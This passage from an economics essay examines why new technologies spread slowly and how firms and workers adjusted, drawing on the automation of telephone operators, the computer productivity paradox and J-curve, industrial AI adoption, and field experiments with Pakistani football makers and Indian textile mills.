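Q(Q − 1) / 2

pairs of people who might want to talk. Four subscribers make six pairs. A fifth can call each of the other four, which brings the total to ten. A hundred subscribers make 4,950 pairs and two hundred make 19,900, so doubling the subscribers roughly quadruples the pairs. At 45,000 subscribers there are more than a billion.

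This meant operators had to reach more switchboard positions, learn more exchange names, and handle more calls that passed through several people. If the cost of manual service rises with the number of pairs of subscribers, so does the saving from a machine that makes each connection cheaper, and a city with ten times as many subscribers would save about a hundred times as much.

That is probably too steep, since people call only a few of the subscribers they could reach. The industry's own figures are another reason for caution, because they show labour per call falling nationally, from 15.5 employees per million calls in 1902 to 12.0 in 1917, before AT&T's first cutover. These averages combine big cities with small towns, so they don't rule out rising costs in the cities.

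The same reasoning explains why the last conversions came so late. In 1940, 43.5 per cent of Americans still lived in rural areas, where exchanges were small and dial service saved little. The Great Depression slowed installation, and a wartime shortage of copper stopped it, but neither lasted long enough to account for decades of delay. Small exchanges had to wait until the equipment improved or the town grew. Santa Catalina had only about 2,000 residents when it switched to dial. This explanation is less certain for the years after 1940 than for earlier ones, because the city data end in that year.

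That year a witness, Rose Sullivan, told a congressional committee that telephone service could be "thoroughly and completely mechanized" in "a few years". The share of telephones on dial had nearly doubled in the previous decade, so her forecast must have seemed reasonable. She was wrong by more than thirty years because many of the remaining telephones were in places where AT&T had the least to gain.

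The economics blogger at Conversable Economist wonders whether AT&T would have moved faster if it had not been a monopoly. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt it. Regulated rates limited AT&T's return on capital, so the company could justify higher prices by spending on new equipment, which gave it a reason to automate. Competition would also have split the market, leaving each firm with fewer subscribers to spread the cost across. Britain's transition from its first automatic exchange to its last manual one lasted from 1912 to 1976, and Australia's lasted from 1912 to 1991. But state postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so neither case shows what competition would have done.

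AT&T's smaller American rivals are a better comparison. A few adopted Strowger's system in the 1890s, especially in rural exchanges where they struggled to provide an operator around the clock. But only a handful did so over 25 years, so competition alone did not make the early machines attractive.

### What happened to the operators

AT&T hired mostly young, white, American-born women as operators. In 1920 about 4 per cent of employed women in that group were telephone operators. Feigenbaum and Gross separately studied the women who were already operators when their city converted to automatic switching and those who reached working age later.

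Women are hard to trace from one census to the next because most changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this with FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach historical records to their ancestors. They followed about 16,000 operators from 1920 to 1930 and 11,000 from 1930 to 1940. Where possible, they matched each operator with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhood. They could then compare operators in cities that converted during the decade with operators in cities that did not, while allowing for changes that affected all working women in a city.

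After a cutover, operators were 8 percentage points less likely to still be telephone-company operators at the next census, a drop of about a third. Women over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all, while the effect on younger women's employment was smaller and less certain. Among former operators who still worked, a cutover raised the chance of having moved to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 points. Few found other work in the telephone industry or at private switchboards in hotels and offices.

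These effects would probably have been larger if operators had usually stayed in the job longer. Turnover reached 40 per cent a year, so many would have left within the decade anyway. The estimates also miss some of the harm. A census taken every ten years doesn't record unemployment in between, and the study measures pay by the typical earnings in an occupation, so it can't detect a wage cut within the same occupation. A 1933 US Women's Bureau survey provides some of the missing evidence. Of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 were working for the telephone company again a year later, 33 had jobs elsewhere, and 27 were in neither group. Many of those who found work had been unemployed first and now earned less.

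To see how automation affected young women who entered the labour market later, Feigenbaum and Gross compared successive age groups in 261 cities that converted by 1940 with those in more than 2,500 that did not. The number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80 per cent immediately after a city converted and did not recover. This removed nearly 2 per cent of the jobs that young, white, American-born women held in those cities, but their overall employment rate hardly changed. More of them became waitresses, typists and secretaries, and most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before.

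The best estimate of the effect on employment is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error is wide enough that a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs cannot quite be ruled out at the 10 per cent level. The new jobs paid slightly less on average. In manufacturing cities and during the Depression, the loss of operator jobs appears to have outweighed the growth in other work.

### Slow across the country, sudden in each city

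Slow diffusion can help a workforce as a whole. According to *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025), automation spread gradually enough over the past four decades for the labour market to absorb roughly two thirds of the resulting shifts in demand for workers. The study also simulates AI adoption reaching the same scale by 2030, and in that simulation the labour market absorbs less than a third of the shifts at first and about another third over the next two decades.

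But a worker's job can disappear quickly even if the technology takes decades to spread across the country. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. The slow national rollout gave operators in Lowell 14 more years but didn't help those in Lawrence. Newspapers sometimes announced a switch months or years ahead, and telephone companies asked local businesses to help find work for the women, but the results for older operators show that this was often not enough.

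Young women entering the labour market faced the same sudden loss of jobs in their city and mostly found other work. They had less to lose because they had not spent years in an occupation that was about to disappear. The public knew about the operators who lost their jobs, because newspapers regularly reported the losses as exchanges converted. This coverage led to government reports and eventually to congressional hearings, but when Congress heard testimony in 1940, 60 per cent of AT&T's telephones already used dial.

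## Computers in firms and the delayed productivity gains, 1970s to 2000s

Computers spread to offices and factories of every kind, whereas AT&T had automated one task inside one company. Economists therefore looked for the effects of computers in national statistics, but for about two decades they could not find them. In July 1987 Robert Solow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists now call this puzzle the Solow paradox. Stand-Up Economist's *Solow's computer age quote* traces the line to a book review in the *New York Times*.

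American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by 3.4 per cent a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.2 per cent a year between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. Growth in total factor productivity also fell, from 2.2 per cent a year to 0.3 per cent in 1979–94.

Productivity growth then picked up for about ten years. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) used a different data series in *The Productivity J-Curve* and put TFP growth at 1.63 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004 and 0.40 per cent from 2005 to 2017. If the faster rate had continued, with the same labour and capital, American output at the end of 2017 would have been about 17 per cent higher. Growth also slowed in other rich countries. In a lecture also called *The Productivity J-Curve*, Syverson (2022) reported that labour productivity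 growth was slower after 2004 in 27 of 32 countries.

Productivity growth accelerated in 1995, 24 years after the first microprocessor and more than 35 years after the integrated circuit of the late 1950s. A good explanation has to account for that delay and for why the boom ended so soon.

### Four explanations

Some economists blamed the statistics. Many computers went to banks, insurers and other service firms, whose output is hard to measure. For example, a cash machine lets customers withdraw money at midnight, but statisticians struggle to count that convenience as output. Such measurement errors probably hid some real gains. But an error that stays the same size lowers the measured level of productivity without changing its growth rate. It can explain a slowdown only if it gets worse around the time growth slows. Syverson makes this point about the slowdown after 2004, and it applies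 equally to the earlier one.

A simpler explanation, the first that Triplett (1999) lists in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, is that firms didn't yet have many computers. By the late 1980s computers made up only about 5 per cent of the value of American business equipment, and ten years earlier the share was half that. If computers earned 1 per cent of national income and their number grew by 20 per cent a year, they would add 1 per cent of 20 per cent, or 0.2 percentage points, to yearly growth. Labour productivity growth had fallen by more than two points, so the effect of even a very successful technology of that size would have been hard to see.

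Raising total factor productivity (TFP) is even harder, because computers count as an input. A computer that earns exactly what it costs raises output per worker but not TFP.

Another explanation was mismanagement. Managers may have bought computers that were not worth their cost, either because the benefits were hard to judge or because rivals were buying them.

Finally, firms may have needed time to reorganise, as Paul David argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. He suggested that an observer in 1900 could have said about dynamos what Solow said about computers. Offices first used computers to produce the same forms and reports as before, just as factories had at first kept their line shafts. In both cases the large gains depended on complementary investment in redesign, training, data and new procedures.

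The parallel made sense of the delay, and David drew it before the boom arrived, which counts in its favour. But he did not say when the gains would come, so nobody can score it as a forecast. It also rests on a single earlier case, in which electrification was only one of several causes. He later argued in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and The Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that a general-purpose technology is likely to produce mismeasurement, disappointed expectations and a slow reorganisation together. That is plausible, but it makes the explanations hard to separate using national data, so data on individual firms are more useful.

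### What happened inside firms

Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt tested whether managers were wasting money on computers by checking whether firms with more of them produced more. In *Paradox Lost?* (1996), they used data on 367 large American firms from 1987 to 1991 and found that, after allowing for labour and other capital, an extra dollar of computers was associated with about 81 cents of extra output a year.

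Computers lose value quickly, so they need a high return to break even. If a computer loses 35 per cent of its value in a year and the interest rate is 7 per cent, its owner needs 42 cents a year for every dollar spent. The return of 81 cents is nearly twice that. Either firms were passing up large profits by not buying more computers, or part of the return attributed to computers came from something else, such as training or good management.

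Their later study, *Computing Productivity* (2003), followed 527 large firms from 1987 to 1994 and compared each firm with its own past, which removes the effect of lasting advantages such as better managers. Over one year, the output growth associated with computers was about what their cost would predict. Over five to seven years, it was up to five times as large. Part of that increase may be a statistical artifact, because errors in the computer data obscure one-year changes more than longer ones. Still, the study is the most direct evidence that firms needed several years to benefit from computers, much less than the decades that the whole economy took.

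In a 2002 study of about 300 large firms, Timothy Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt looked for what firms needed besides computers to become more productive. They surveyed human-resources managers about the use of teams and whether workers could decide the pace and method of their own work, then combined the answers with data on computers and employees' skills. Firms with more computers tended to have more decentralised work and more skilled staff, and computers were associated with larger gains in output in firms that also had these features.

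In a 1998 summary of their research, Brynjolfsson and Hitt reported that firms with both computers and decentralised work were about 5 per cent more productive than firms with neither. Firms that bought computers but kept their old ways of working could do worse than firms that changed nothing, as in Feigenbaum and Gross's model of telephone switching.

These results are strong evidence against mismanagement as a general explanation, but weaker evidence that reorganisation caused the gains. The survey covered working practices only once, in the mid-1990s, so it cannot show that firms reorganised after they bought computers. Well-run firms may simply have both bought computers and reorganised.

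### The productivity J-curve

The firm studies suggest that much of firms' spending on computers went to things accountants do not record as assets. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson worked out how this affects national statistics.

A firm with 100 workers might make 100 units a year. If it moves ten of them to designing a new ordering system for a year, it makes only 90 units, and its measured productivity falls by 10 per cent because the statistics don't count the system as output. The next year the ten workers return to their old jobs and, with the new system, the firm makes 102 units. The extra two units are a return on the previous year's work, but the statistics don't count the system as an input, so measured productivity rises to 2 per cent above its original level.

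The same logic works for a whole economy. The standard formula for TFP growth is

g_A = g_Y − s × g_L − (1 − s) × g_K

Each g is a yearly growth rate. Y is counted output, L is labour, K is counted capital, and s is labour's share of income.

Now suppose that firms also produce uncounted assets, such as new procedures and trained staff, and let η be the share of these assets in total output. If production of these assets grows at the rate g_I, true output grows at (1 − η) × g_Y + η × g_I. Labour's share of this larger total is only (1 − η) × s, and the rest belongs to capital, both counted and uncounted. Syverson simplifies by assuming that the two stocks of capital grow at the same rate, g_K. Subtracting the growth of inputs from the growth of output then gives true TFP growth:

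g_A* = (1 − η) × g_A + η × (g_I − g_K)

Solving for the measured rate gives

g_A = [g_A* − η × (g_I − g_K)] / (1 − η)

When firms increase their uncounted investment much faster than their capital grows, the second term in the brackets is large and measured growth falls below true growth. When they cut that investment but keep using what they have built, the term turns negative and measured growth rises above true growth.

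In the hypothetical example below, true TFP always grows by 1 per cent a year, capital grows by 4 per cent, and η is 5 per cent.

| Stage | Growth of uncounted investment | Measured TFP growth |
|---|---|---|
| Firms build new systems | 24% | 0% |
| Investment settles down | 5% | 1% |
| Firms cut back and use what they built | −14% | 2% |

The productivity statistics would show stagnation followed by a boom, even though firms were improving at the same speed throughout. This dip and later rise form the J-curve.

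To apply this to real data, economists need to estimate the size of the uncounted investment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred it from the stock market, reasoning that investors pay for useful procedures and skills even if accountants don't count them. For listed American companies, a dollar of ordinary assets added about a dollar to market value, while a dollar of accumulated research and development (R&D) added roughly two to three dollars.

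The calculation for computers lacked comparable company data, so it used a 2002 estimate by Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Shinkyu Yang that a dollar of computers was associated with about $12 of market value. The margin of error ran from roughly $4 to $20. The calculation rounded the estimate down to $10, which implies $9 of uncounted assets for every dollar of computers.

On this basis, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated in the published version of the paper (2021) that TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figures showed. Most of the gap came from software. For 2016, Syverson put the gap at 12.4 per cent for software and 3.7 per cent for hardware. R&D produced almost no J-curve because firms had increased it at a steady rate for decades.

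These corrections are large, but the corrected figures for computers only begin to diverge noticeably from the official ones in the 1990s, after Solow's remark. The J-curve therefore cannot explain the paradox that people most often use it to explain. The small number of computers, along with real delays in learning to use them, better explains the lack of visible gains in the 1970s and 1980s.

In the 2018 version, the correction raises TFP growth in 1995–2004 from 1.63 to 2.53 per cent, which means that firms were still building uncounted assets faster than they were using them. The boom of those years was therefore not the later phase of the J-curve, when earlier investment raises measured productivity. The correction raises growth in 2005–17 by less, from 0.40 to 0.85 per cent, so it makes the slowdown after 2004 larger, a view Syverson still held in 2022.

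### Real losses in factories that adopted AI

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found that some firms actually get worse when they adopt AI, whereas in the accounting version of the J-curve they only appear to. The researchers helped the US Census Bureau design questions about uses of AI such as machine vision and equipment maintenance for a mandatory 2021 survey of factories. The survey predates the spread of generative AI. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8 per cent of about 28,500 plants used AI at all, and few of those used it intensively.

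The researchers estimated in three ways how using one standard deviation more AI affects the TFP of a plant or firm.

| Comparison | Difference in TFP |
|---|---|
| Similar plants in 2021 | −1.33% |
| Plants whose use of AI depended on having the expertise | about −44% |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | about −2% |

The middle figure is an attempt to isolate the effect of AI use on productivity. Plants that did not report a lack of AI expertise used somewhat more AI, and the study assumed that this answer was otherwise unrelated to productivity. The estimate applies only to plants whose AI use depended on whether they lacked expertise, about 3 per cent of the sample, and many of these had relatively little digital data.

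This result is open to doubt because a plant that has seriously looked into AI is more likely to notice that it lacks the expertise. If such plants are also better run, this method would attribute to AI a productivity gap that comes from management. McElheran and colleagues checked job shops, which make small custom orders, and plants that were their firm's only site. In both groups, expertise did not predict the use of AI, and a plant's answer about expertise had no clear relation to productivity, which is somewhat reassuring. The small losses in the other two comparisons are still the safer guide to how AI affects a typical adopter.

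The study also gives evidence of what went wrong. Plants that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut their workforces. Among these, plants at least 25 years old lost the most. They also dropped useful management practices, such as reviewing performance figures with frontline workers. By the study's estimate, this accounts for about half of their losses.

These factories were cutting jobs while their productivity was falling. That order matters for the gradualism argument, because a government that waited for productivity gains as a sign that AI was affecting workers would have acted too late.

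Firms that used AI in 2017 and survived until 2021 grew faster than others in employment, sales and labour productivity. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with 0.8 per cent growth in employment over those four years, while total manufacturing employment fell by 1.5 per cent. This growth fits the rising half of the J-curve, but the result excludes firms that closed. The researchers also did not know when each plant had started using AI, so they could not tell how long the early losses lasted.

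Managers gave mostly practical reasons for holding back on AI. About 43 per cent cited cost and 28 per cent cited difficulty finding a use for it, while only about 1 per cent cited uncertainty about regulations or standards. Cheaper and more useful products could quickly remove the first two obstacles.

### Whether the gains lasted, and whether the theory can fail

Robert Gordon, an economic historian at Northwestern University, argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the productivity boom from computers was brief because they changed less than earlier inventions such as running water, electricity and the car. He thinks productivity growth slowed after 2004 because firms had by then made most of the gains from computerising their offices.

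Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, offer a partial reply. They applied the stock-market method to listed firms in five countries from 2006 to 2020 and found that official figures understated TFP growth by up to 1.6 percentage points a year in the United States, but by much less in France, Germany, Japan and Britain. They take this to mean that American firms spent heavily on software and reorganisation, while firms in the other four countries spent less.

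Yet even if the American correction is right, it raises measured productivity in the boom years as well as the slow ones, and the slowdown remains in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' own figures. Gordon is right that the measured surge was short, but that doesn't establish his claim that computers can add little more to productivity, since a technology can produce more than one surge.

*Return of the Solow Paradox?* (2014), by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and three co-authors, examined manufacturing industries that use computers, excluding those that make them. On some measures, productivity grew faster in the industries with more computers, but not after the late 1990s. Where productivity rose, it rose because employment fell even faster than output. The fall in output is hard to explain if reorganised firms are expected to cut their costs, lower their prices and sell more.

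Defenders of the J-curve can reply that manufacturing is a small part of the economy and that many of its industries were losing sales to Chinese imports in those years. Industry averages also combine firms that had reorganised with firms that had only bought computers. These points somewhat weaken the case against the J-curve, but they are not evidence of productivity gains.

The most serious worry is that the J-curve can be used to explain away any disappointing result. Rising productivity is taken as proof that the technology works, while a fall is put down to investment that nobody can see. In 2018 Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that AI could explain the shortfall in American output growth for 2017 if firms had made $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment for every dollar of visible spending on AI, which they called "not implausible". But the equivalent estimates for computers range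 from $4 to $20, and with a range that wide, hidden investment would look like a plausible explanation for a great many shortfalls. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conceded that AI spending before 2017 was too small to explain much of the earlier weakness.

Bounfour and colleagues' handling of unfavourable estimates is more troubling. In some countries the market valued a dollar of software or R&D at less than a dollar, which implies no hidden investment. They treated these estimates as anomalies and replaced them with the five-country average. There may be good statistical reasons for doing so, but it means they cannot count the result as a test of whether hidden investment exists.

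The theory can still be tested if people state in advance what would count against it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose one such test. If firms' investment in a new technology creates no significant hidden assets, the technology is not general-purpose, at least at that time. Their method also does not find a J-curve everywhere, since its correction for R&D is near zero. However, passing the stock-market test is weak support for the theory, because share prices can reflect a bubble or a monopoly as easily as good procedures.

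Once firms slow their complementary investment, measured productivity has to rise faster than true productivity, which provides a harder test. Hardware may already have reached that stage, but the 2018 estimate of the effect in 2016 was only about 0.2 percentage points a year, far too little to produce a boom.

The best test of the J-curve would follow individual firms, including those that close. Large firms in the 1990s took five to seven years to show the full gains from computers. If the factories that were using AI in 2021 are still less productive in 2028 than similar factories that were not, they will not have followed the J-curve.

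## Experiments on change inside firms: football makers in Pakistan and textile mills in India

Firms that adopt a technology usually differ from firms that do not, so comparing them can't show what held the non-adopters back. Economists can avoid this problem by offering the same profitable change to randomly chosen firms and observing their response. In two such experiments, with football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan, and textile mills near Mumbai, researchers removed most of the cost of a change and gave firms direct access to it, so any remaining delay had to have another cause.

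### A cutting die that saved material

Sialkot has about 135 football manufacturers, which together make around 30 million balls a year. A standard ball has 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels. A cutter places a metal die by hand on a sheet of artificial leather and brings a hydraulic press down on it, cutting two panels at a time. Hexagons fit together without gaps, so only about 8 per cent of the sheet is wasted. Pentagons leave gaps, and even experienced cutters wasted 20 to 24 per cent.

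Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2015) describe in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* how they developed a better die for cutting pentagons. They first offered a consultant $4,125 to develop an improvement, but he could not find one. Then one of the economists, Eric Verhoogen, noticed an unfamiliar cutting pattern in a YouTube video of a Chinese factory. He and his wife, the architect Annalisa Guzzini, designed a die that used the same pattern, which mathematicians had published in 1990. A cutter got about 250 pentagons from a sheet with the old die and at least 272 with the new one.

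At the median firm, this cut the cost of material for pentagons by about 6.8 per cent. Pentagons use a third of the material, and material makes up 46 per cent of the cost of a ball, so the total cost fell by about 1 per cent. That is a worthwhile saving in an industry with profit margins of 8 per cent. Even if cutters took twice as long over pentagons and firms paid them for the extra time, the median firm would save $413 a month. It could recover the full cost of switching, about $200 per cutter, in 43 days.

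In May 2012 the researchers gave 35 firms the die, a blueprint and a half-hour demonstration. Another 18 firms received $300 in cash, and 79 received nothing. The researchers expected the 35 to adopt the die quickly, and had designed the experiment to study how it would then spread to the others. After 15 months, only five of the 35 firms and one of the 79 that received nothing had made more than 1,000 balls with it.

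### Why cutters advised against it

When the researchers asked 18 of the firms why they had not adopted the die, ten said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to use it. More than 90 per cent of Sialkot's firms paid cutters by the piece, so a cutter earned nothing extra for saving material and lost money if he worked more slowly. In later tests, cutters averaged 2 minutes 52 seconds per sheet with the new die and about 2 minutes 15 seconds with the old one.

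A practised cutter's hourly earnings would have fallen by only about 5 per cent, or roughly $8 a month for someone earning $150, because each sheet now gave more pentagons and pentagons take up about a third of cutting time. But cutters could not know this in advance, and they expected to be slower still while they learned. An owner could easily have covered the loss from the savings if he had known how large they were.

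Owners often relied on their cutters to tell them how well the die worked. One cutter privately told the survey team that he could get 10 to 12 extra panels from a sheet, then told the owner, with the team present, that it was "only 2 to 4". The owner asked him to cut a sheet on the spot. He cut 275 pentagons in under two and a half minutes, and the firm later adopted the die.

Atkin and colleagues use a model to explain why an owner would trust a cutter's advice about a new die, even though the owner should know that the cutter has his own reasons to dislike a slower one. In the model, a new die can be one of three types.

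| Type of new die | Better for the owner? | Better for the cutter? | Cutter's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower, saves no material | No | No | Reject |
| Slower, saves material | Yes | No | Reject |
| Faster, uses the same material | Yes | Yes | Adopt |

The cutter's advice is wrong for the owner only in the middle row. An owner who hears "reject" can't tell whether the die belongs in the first row or the second. Put simply, she should still follow the advice if

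p₂ × gain < p₁ × loss

Here p₁ is the chance that a new die is slower and saves no material, and p₂ is the chance that it is slower but saves material. The loss is what she would lose by adopting the first kind, and the gain is what she would gain by adopting the second. If slow dies that save material are rare, listening to the cutter is sensible on average, even though it leads her to reject this one.

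Sialkot's own history supports the model. In 1994 firms began replacing dies that cut one pentagon with dies that cut two, which were much faster and wasted about the same amount of material. All 14 owners who could remember the timing said they had switched within six months of hearing about the two-pentagon die, and 23 of 24 recalled no resistance from cutters. These are memories from 20 years later, but the contrast with the experiment's die is large. The one firm that adopted the experiment's die without receiving it free also fits the model. It was among the largest in the city, paid its cutters a monthly salary plus a bonus, and eventually bought 40 of the dies.

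### A month's pay for a demonstration

In September 2013 the researchers tested whether pay was the obstacle. Of the firms that had received the die, 31 were still in business. The researchers reminded 16 of them about the die and offered another demonstration. They did the same for the other 15, but also explained the conflict over pay to the owner and offered bonuses of $150 to one cutter and $120 to one printer, each about a month's earnings. (Printers had to adapt to the new layout of the panels.) To earn the full bonus, each worker had to show the owner that he could use the new die, or its panels, competently. The cutter's target was 272 pentagons from one sheet in three minutes.

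| | Offered bonuses | Reminder only |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15 | 16 |
| Had not yet adopted | 13 | 13 |
| Adopted within six months | 5 | 0 |
| Adopted in the following six months | 0 | 1 |

The offer raised the probability of adoption by 32 percentage points in the first six months. Because there were so few firms, the researchers also checked how often chance alone would produce such a result. They recalculated it for all 25.9 million ways they could have divided the firms, and none gave a larger effect. Under a stricter definition of adoption, the result after a year was less certain, because about 12 per cent of the divisions gave a larger effect.

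The bonuses probably didn't work just by making adoption cheaper. An owner who had turned down savings of $413 a month had little reason to change his mind over a one-off payment of about $300, most of which went to his workers. The researchers estimated that a subsidy of that size would have raised adoption by at most 10 percentage points, unless owners had thought the die almost certain to fail. The effect of the bonus is harder to separate from that of the explanation that came with it. Some owners may have adopted the die because they learned why their cutters were complaining.

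Eight of the 13 firms in the bonus group still hadn't adopted the die, so pay was only part of the problem. Some of these firms' owners refused to take part, and at one firm the cutter turned down the money because it was not worth "all the tensions in future".

Owners were also slow to change how they paid people. Ten of 24 firms left their head cutter's pay unchanged over 13 months in which prices rose by 8.4 per cent. The most common reason owners gave for not rewarding use of the die was that workers would come to expect further rewards.

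The gradualism argument depends on how large the obstacles to adoption are, as well as on whether they exist. If a month's pay can end a delay, that delay does not give society dependable time to respond, because a company selling a technology has a strong incentive to find out who objects and pay them. Nobody made a living selling the die in Sialkot. Atkin and colleagues suspect that a salesman would have met the same resistance, since owners might not let him in after hearing their workers' opinion, but the experiment can't confirm this.

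### Free consulting for Indian textile mills

The Indian trial was designed to change how whole factories worked. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, who reported it in *Does Management Matter?* (2011), hired a large international consulting firm to introduce 38 standard management practices in cotton-weaving mills. These included maintaining machines regularly, recording why they broke down and keeping the factory floor tidy.

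The researchers approached 66 firms. Only 17 accepted the free consulting, which would have cost a firm about $250,000 at commercial rates. Most of those that refused said that they did not need help or that senior managers could not spare a day a week. The 17 firms averaged about 270 employees, and the study collected data on 28 of their plants. Consultants spent a month at every plant in the experiment identifying what could be improved. They then spent four more months helping randomly chosen plants make the changes.

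Bloom and colleagues report in the published version of the study (2013) that the extra help raised productivity by 17 per cent in the first year. Within three years the firms that received it had opened more plants. According to Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of trials in business and innovation policy, defects fell by about a third, inventories fell by about a sixth and output rose by 9.4 per cent. Estimated profits rose by about $325,000 a year, more than the commercial price of the consulting.

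The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The 2011 draft put the productivity gain at 11 per cent, a large difference for the same experiment. The 17 firms were also volunteers. Their assets and management quality were similar to those of the firms that refused, but the volunteers may have been more willing to change.

Most owners had not made these changes before because they did not know about them or did not believe they would help. Some had never heard of standard operating procedures or of target levels for stocks. Many said that their quality matched that of other local firms, so they did not need a system to control it. They could learn little from that comparison, because the other local firms were badly run too. In Sialkot, by contrast, the researchers had given the owners the information directly, but many owners believed their cutters instead.

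The trial also helps explain why computers and decentralised work tended to go together in the American firms of the 1990s. In the Indian plants, better management caused both. Plants had to record and analyse defects by shift, loom and design, so they used computers more. Owners used the same data to check on their plant managers from a distance, and began to leave the managers more decisions on hiring, pay and investment.

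### Structural inertia and the survival of badly run firms

In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman proposed a general reason why organisations are slow to change. Customers, investors and courts prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they have done. An organisation becomes reliable by repeating the same routines, and the better established these are, the harder they are to change. Reliable organisations survive more often, so over time an industry fills up with organisations that resist change. Changing a core feature, such as the main technology or the lines of authority, is dangerous because the organisation loses the reliability of its old routines before the new ones become reliable.

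On this theory, inertia is a side effect of success. The piece rates in Sialkot fit the theory well. They had suited firms that made the same product in much the same way for decades, and they became a problem only when a die arrived that saved material but slowed the work. Atkin and colleagues similarly conclude that firms in technically stable industries may adapt less easily than those used to change.

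The Indian mills fit the theory less well. If selection favours reliable organisations, mills with disorderly stores and no quality control should have lost out to better ones. They survived because competition was weak. Bloom and colleagues attribute the weak competition to limits on managers' time, which kept the better firms from growing at the others' expense. Reliability is therefore very unlikely to explain why the mills were slow to change. Neither experiment tested Hannan and Freeman's other main claim, that changing an organisation's core makes it more likely to fail.

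### Nine years later

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues went back to the mills nine years after the trial began (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). The plants that had received the full consulting had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but were still well ahead of the control plants. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firms, but few had reached other firms in the study.

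The later evidence on productivity is weaker than the evidence on practices. Innovation Growth Lab reports that treated plants ran 26.7 per cent more looms per employee. But a World Bank brief on the follow-up, also by Bloom and colleagues (2018), says neither the increase in looms nor the fall in the number of workers was statistically significant.

When the researchers asked why practices had disappeared, firms often mentioned that a manager had left or that the directors lacked time. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, who study organisations with computer simulations, described in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001) how a shortage of time can undo improvements. Output depends on the hours people spend producing and how much they can produce per hour, which Repenning and Sterman call capability. Capability declines as machines wear out and trained people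 leave. People can rebuild it by spending time on maintenance, training and better methods, but this takes hours away from production, and the benefit comes later.

A hypothetical team works 40 hours a week and starts out making 10 units an hour. Its capability falls by 5 per cent each month, and every weekly hour of improvement work adds 0.125 units an hour per month. Four hours of improvement work a week are just enough to keep its capability at 10 units an hour.

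| Weekly hours on improvement | Weekly output at the start | After 3 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 343 | 216 |
| 4 | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| 8 | 320 | 366 | 467 |

When a manager doubles the time for improvement, output drops at once and takes about three months to recover. This is a real loss of goods to sell, unlike the fall in measured productivity in the accounting version of the J-curve. Cancelling all improvement work raises output immediately, and the manager may conclude that the workers had been slacking. When output later falls, the obvious response is to press them harder, which leaves even less time for maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

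The Indian plants avoided the dip in output that the capability trap predicts, at least over the first year as a whole. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the consultants did much of the extra work for free. After they left, managers had to do that work themselves, and the plants dropped half the practices, roughly as the theory would predict. But nobody measured how managers divided their time, and a practice can also end because a manager leaves, even in a firm with time to spare.

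### Kotter's eight steps

In *Leading Change: Why Transformation Efforts Fail* (1995), John Kotter of Harvard Business School set out eight steps for keeping a change going, based on his observations of more than 100 companies. He advised leaders to create a sense of urgency, form a powerful coalition, develop a vision, communicate it, remove obstacles, produce early successes, build on them, and anchor the change in the company's culture.

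Each step addresses one way that support can fail. Urgency matters because people won't give up a familiar routine until keeping it looks riskier than changing it. A coalition is needed because a single executive can't overrule every department that objects. Early successes keep sceptics from regaining control while the main benefits are still years away, and anchoring protects the change when its sponsor leaves.

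The experiments give some support to two of these ideas. Kotter's list of obstacles to remove includes pay systems that set employees' interests against the change, which was the problem in Sialkot. The Indian plants often lost practices when a manager left, as he would expect when a change had not become part of the culture.

Kotter's insistence on working through the steps in order has less support. The researchers in Sialkot went straight to the issue of pay without creating urgency or building a coalition, and five firms adopted the die. This is only a mild objection, because replacing a die is a much smaller change than transforming a company. A stronger objection is that Kotter had no comparison group. Leaders who failed may have followed many of the same steps. Jones, Firth and Ogunseyin examined 200 case studies of organisational change and found that using Kotter's model did not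 necessarily bring success.

### Do 70 per cent of change programmes fail?

The claim that 70 per cent of attempts at organisational change fail, which writers on management often repeat, began as a guess about something narrower. In *Reengineering the Corporation* (1993), the consultants Michael Hammer and James Champy offered an "unscientific estimate" that 50 to 70 per cent of companies that redesigned their processes from scratch did not get the dramatic results they wanted. The figure is not a measured rate, so it is not good evidence that institutions will be slow to adopt AI.

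Later writers dropped the lower figure and the caveat. StrategyU's blog post *Do 70% of change initiatives really fail?* traces the popularity of the 70% figure to a 2000 *Harvard Business Review* article in which Michael Beer and Nitin Nohria called it a "brutal fact" and gave no source. Kotter gave a similar figure in 2008, but he included needed changes that nobody had started and changes that finished late or over budget.

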